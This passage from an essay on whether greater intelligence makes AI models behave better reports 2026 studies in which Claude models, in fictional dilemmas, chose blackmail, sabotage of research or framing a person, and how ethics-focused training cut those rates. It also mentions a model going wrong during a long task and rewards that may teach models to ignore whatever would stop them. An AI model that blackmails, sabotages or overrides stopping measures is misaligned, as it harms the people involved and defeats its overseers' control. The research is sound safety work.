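Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases. The table gives the rates after different kinds of extra training, with the amount of text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

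| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

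The advice training used ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma, whereas in the test the AI itself had to act. This training worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did best on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on examples like the test mostly improved scores on that test, which is risky because it can hide a fault without fixing it.

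The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. In one step, Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of unethical choices rose back to 19 per cent. Documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, also helped, reducing blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment.

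Ethics professors also give reasoned advice about moral problems, but they don't behave noticeably better than their colleagues. Training changes a model's dispositions much more directly than a career in philosophy changes a person's, so the two findings are compatible. The experiments give Railton some support, because the model's ethical reasoning and conduct improved together. But the improvement came from teaching the model ethics, not from making it more capable. Kutasov and colleagues mention in passing that Claude Opus 4, the larger model of the same generation, was more prone to this kind of misconduct than Sonnet 4.

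Their success may not extend far. In December 2026 Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true if good training carries over to some new situations and not to others. Kutasov and colleagues used older models and fictional dilemmas, while Mythos 5 went wrong during a long technical task. Anthropic had been using methods like theirs since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably received such training too.

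*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the orthogonality thesis itself. Before the usual alignment training, the researchers gave models documents that discussed how an AI should behave. Two models that received identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been given different documents. This is consistent with the idea that designers can vary a model's values without varying its intelligence, at least within the range of values tested. The experiment doesn't show whether greater intelligence would have pushed both models toward the same values.

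### What a fair comparison would need

When a company releases a stronger model, it has usually changed much more than the model's capability. It may have used new data, rewards and safety training, and any of these could change the model's conduct. Mythos 5.1 may behave better than Mythos 5 because Anthropic corrected a fault, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse than its predecessor because something went wrong in its training.

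Capability and misconduct may have a common cause. Developers make models more capable partly by rewarding them for finishing hard tasks, and if AISI's suspicion is right, those rewards can also teach a model to ignore anything that would stop it from finishing. Ambition may likewise have driven both the studies and the crimes of the SS men with doctorates. A link produced this way would not show that intelligence itself makes anyone behave worse.

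A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same text, give them all the same alignment training, and test them in situations they could not recognise as tests. It would also have to separate a model's tendency to attempt harm from its ability to cause it, perhaps by recording failed attempts as well as successful ones. None of the comparisons between GPT or Claude models meets these conditions.

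In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten common faults, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving a model's general ability. The best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make powerful models safe. But the larger models still needed the training, so the result gives little reason to think that intelligence alone would have corrected the faults.
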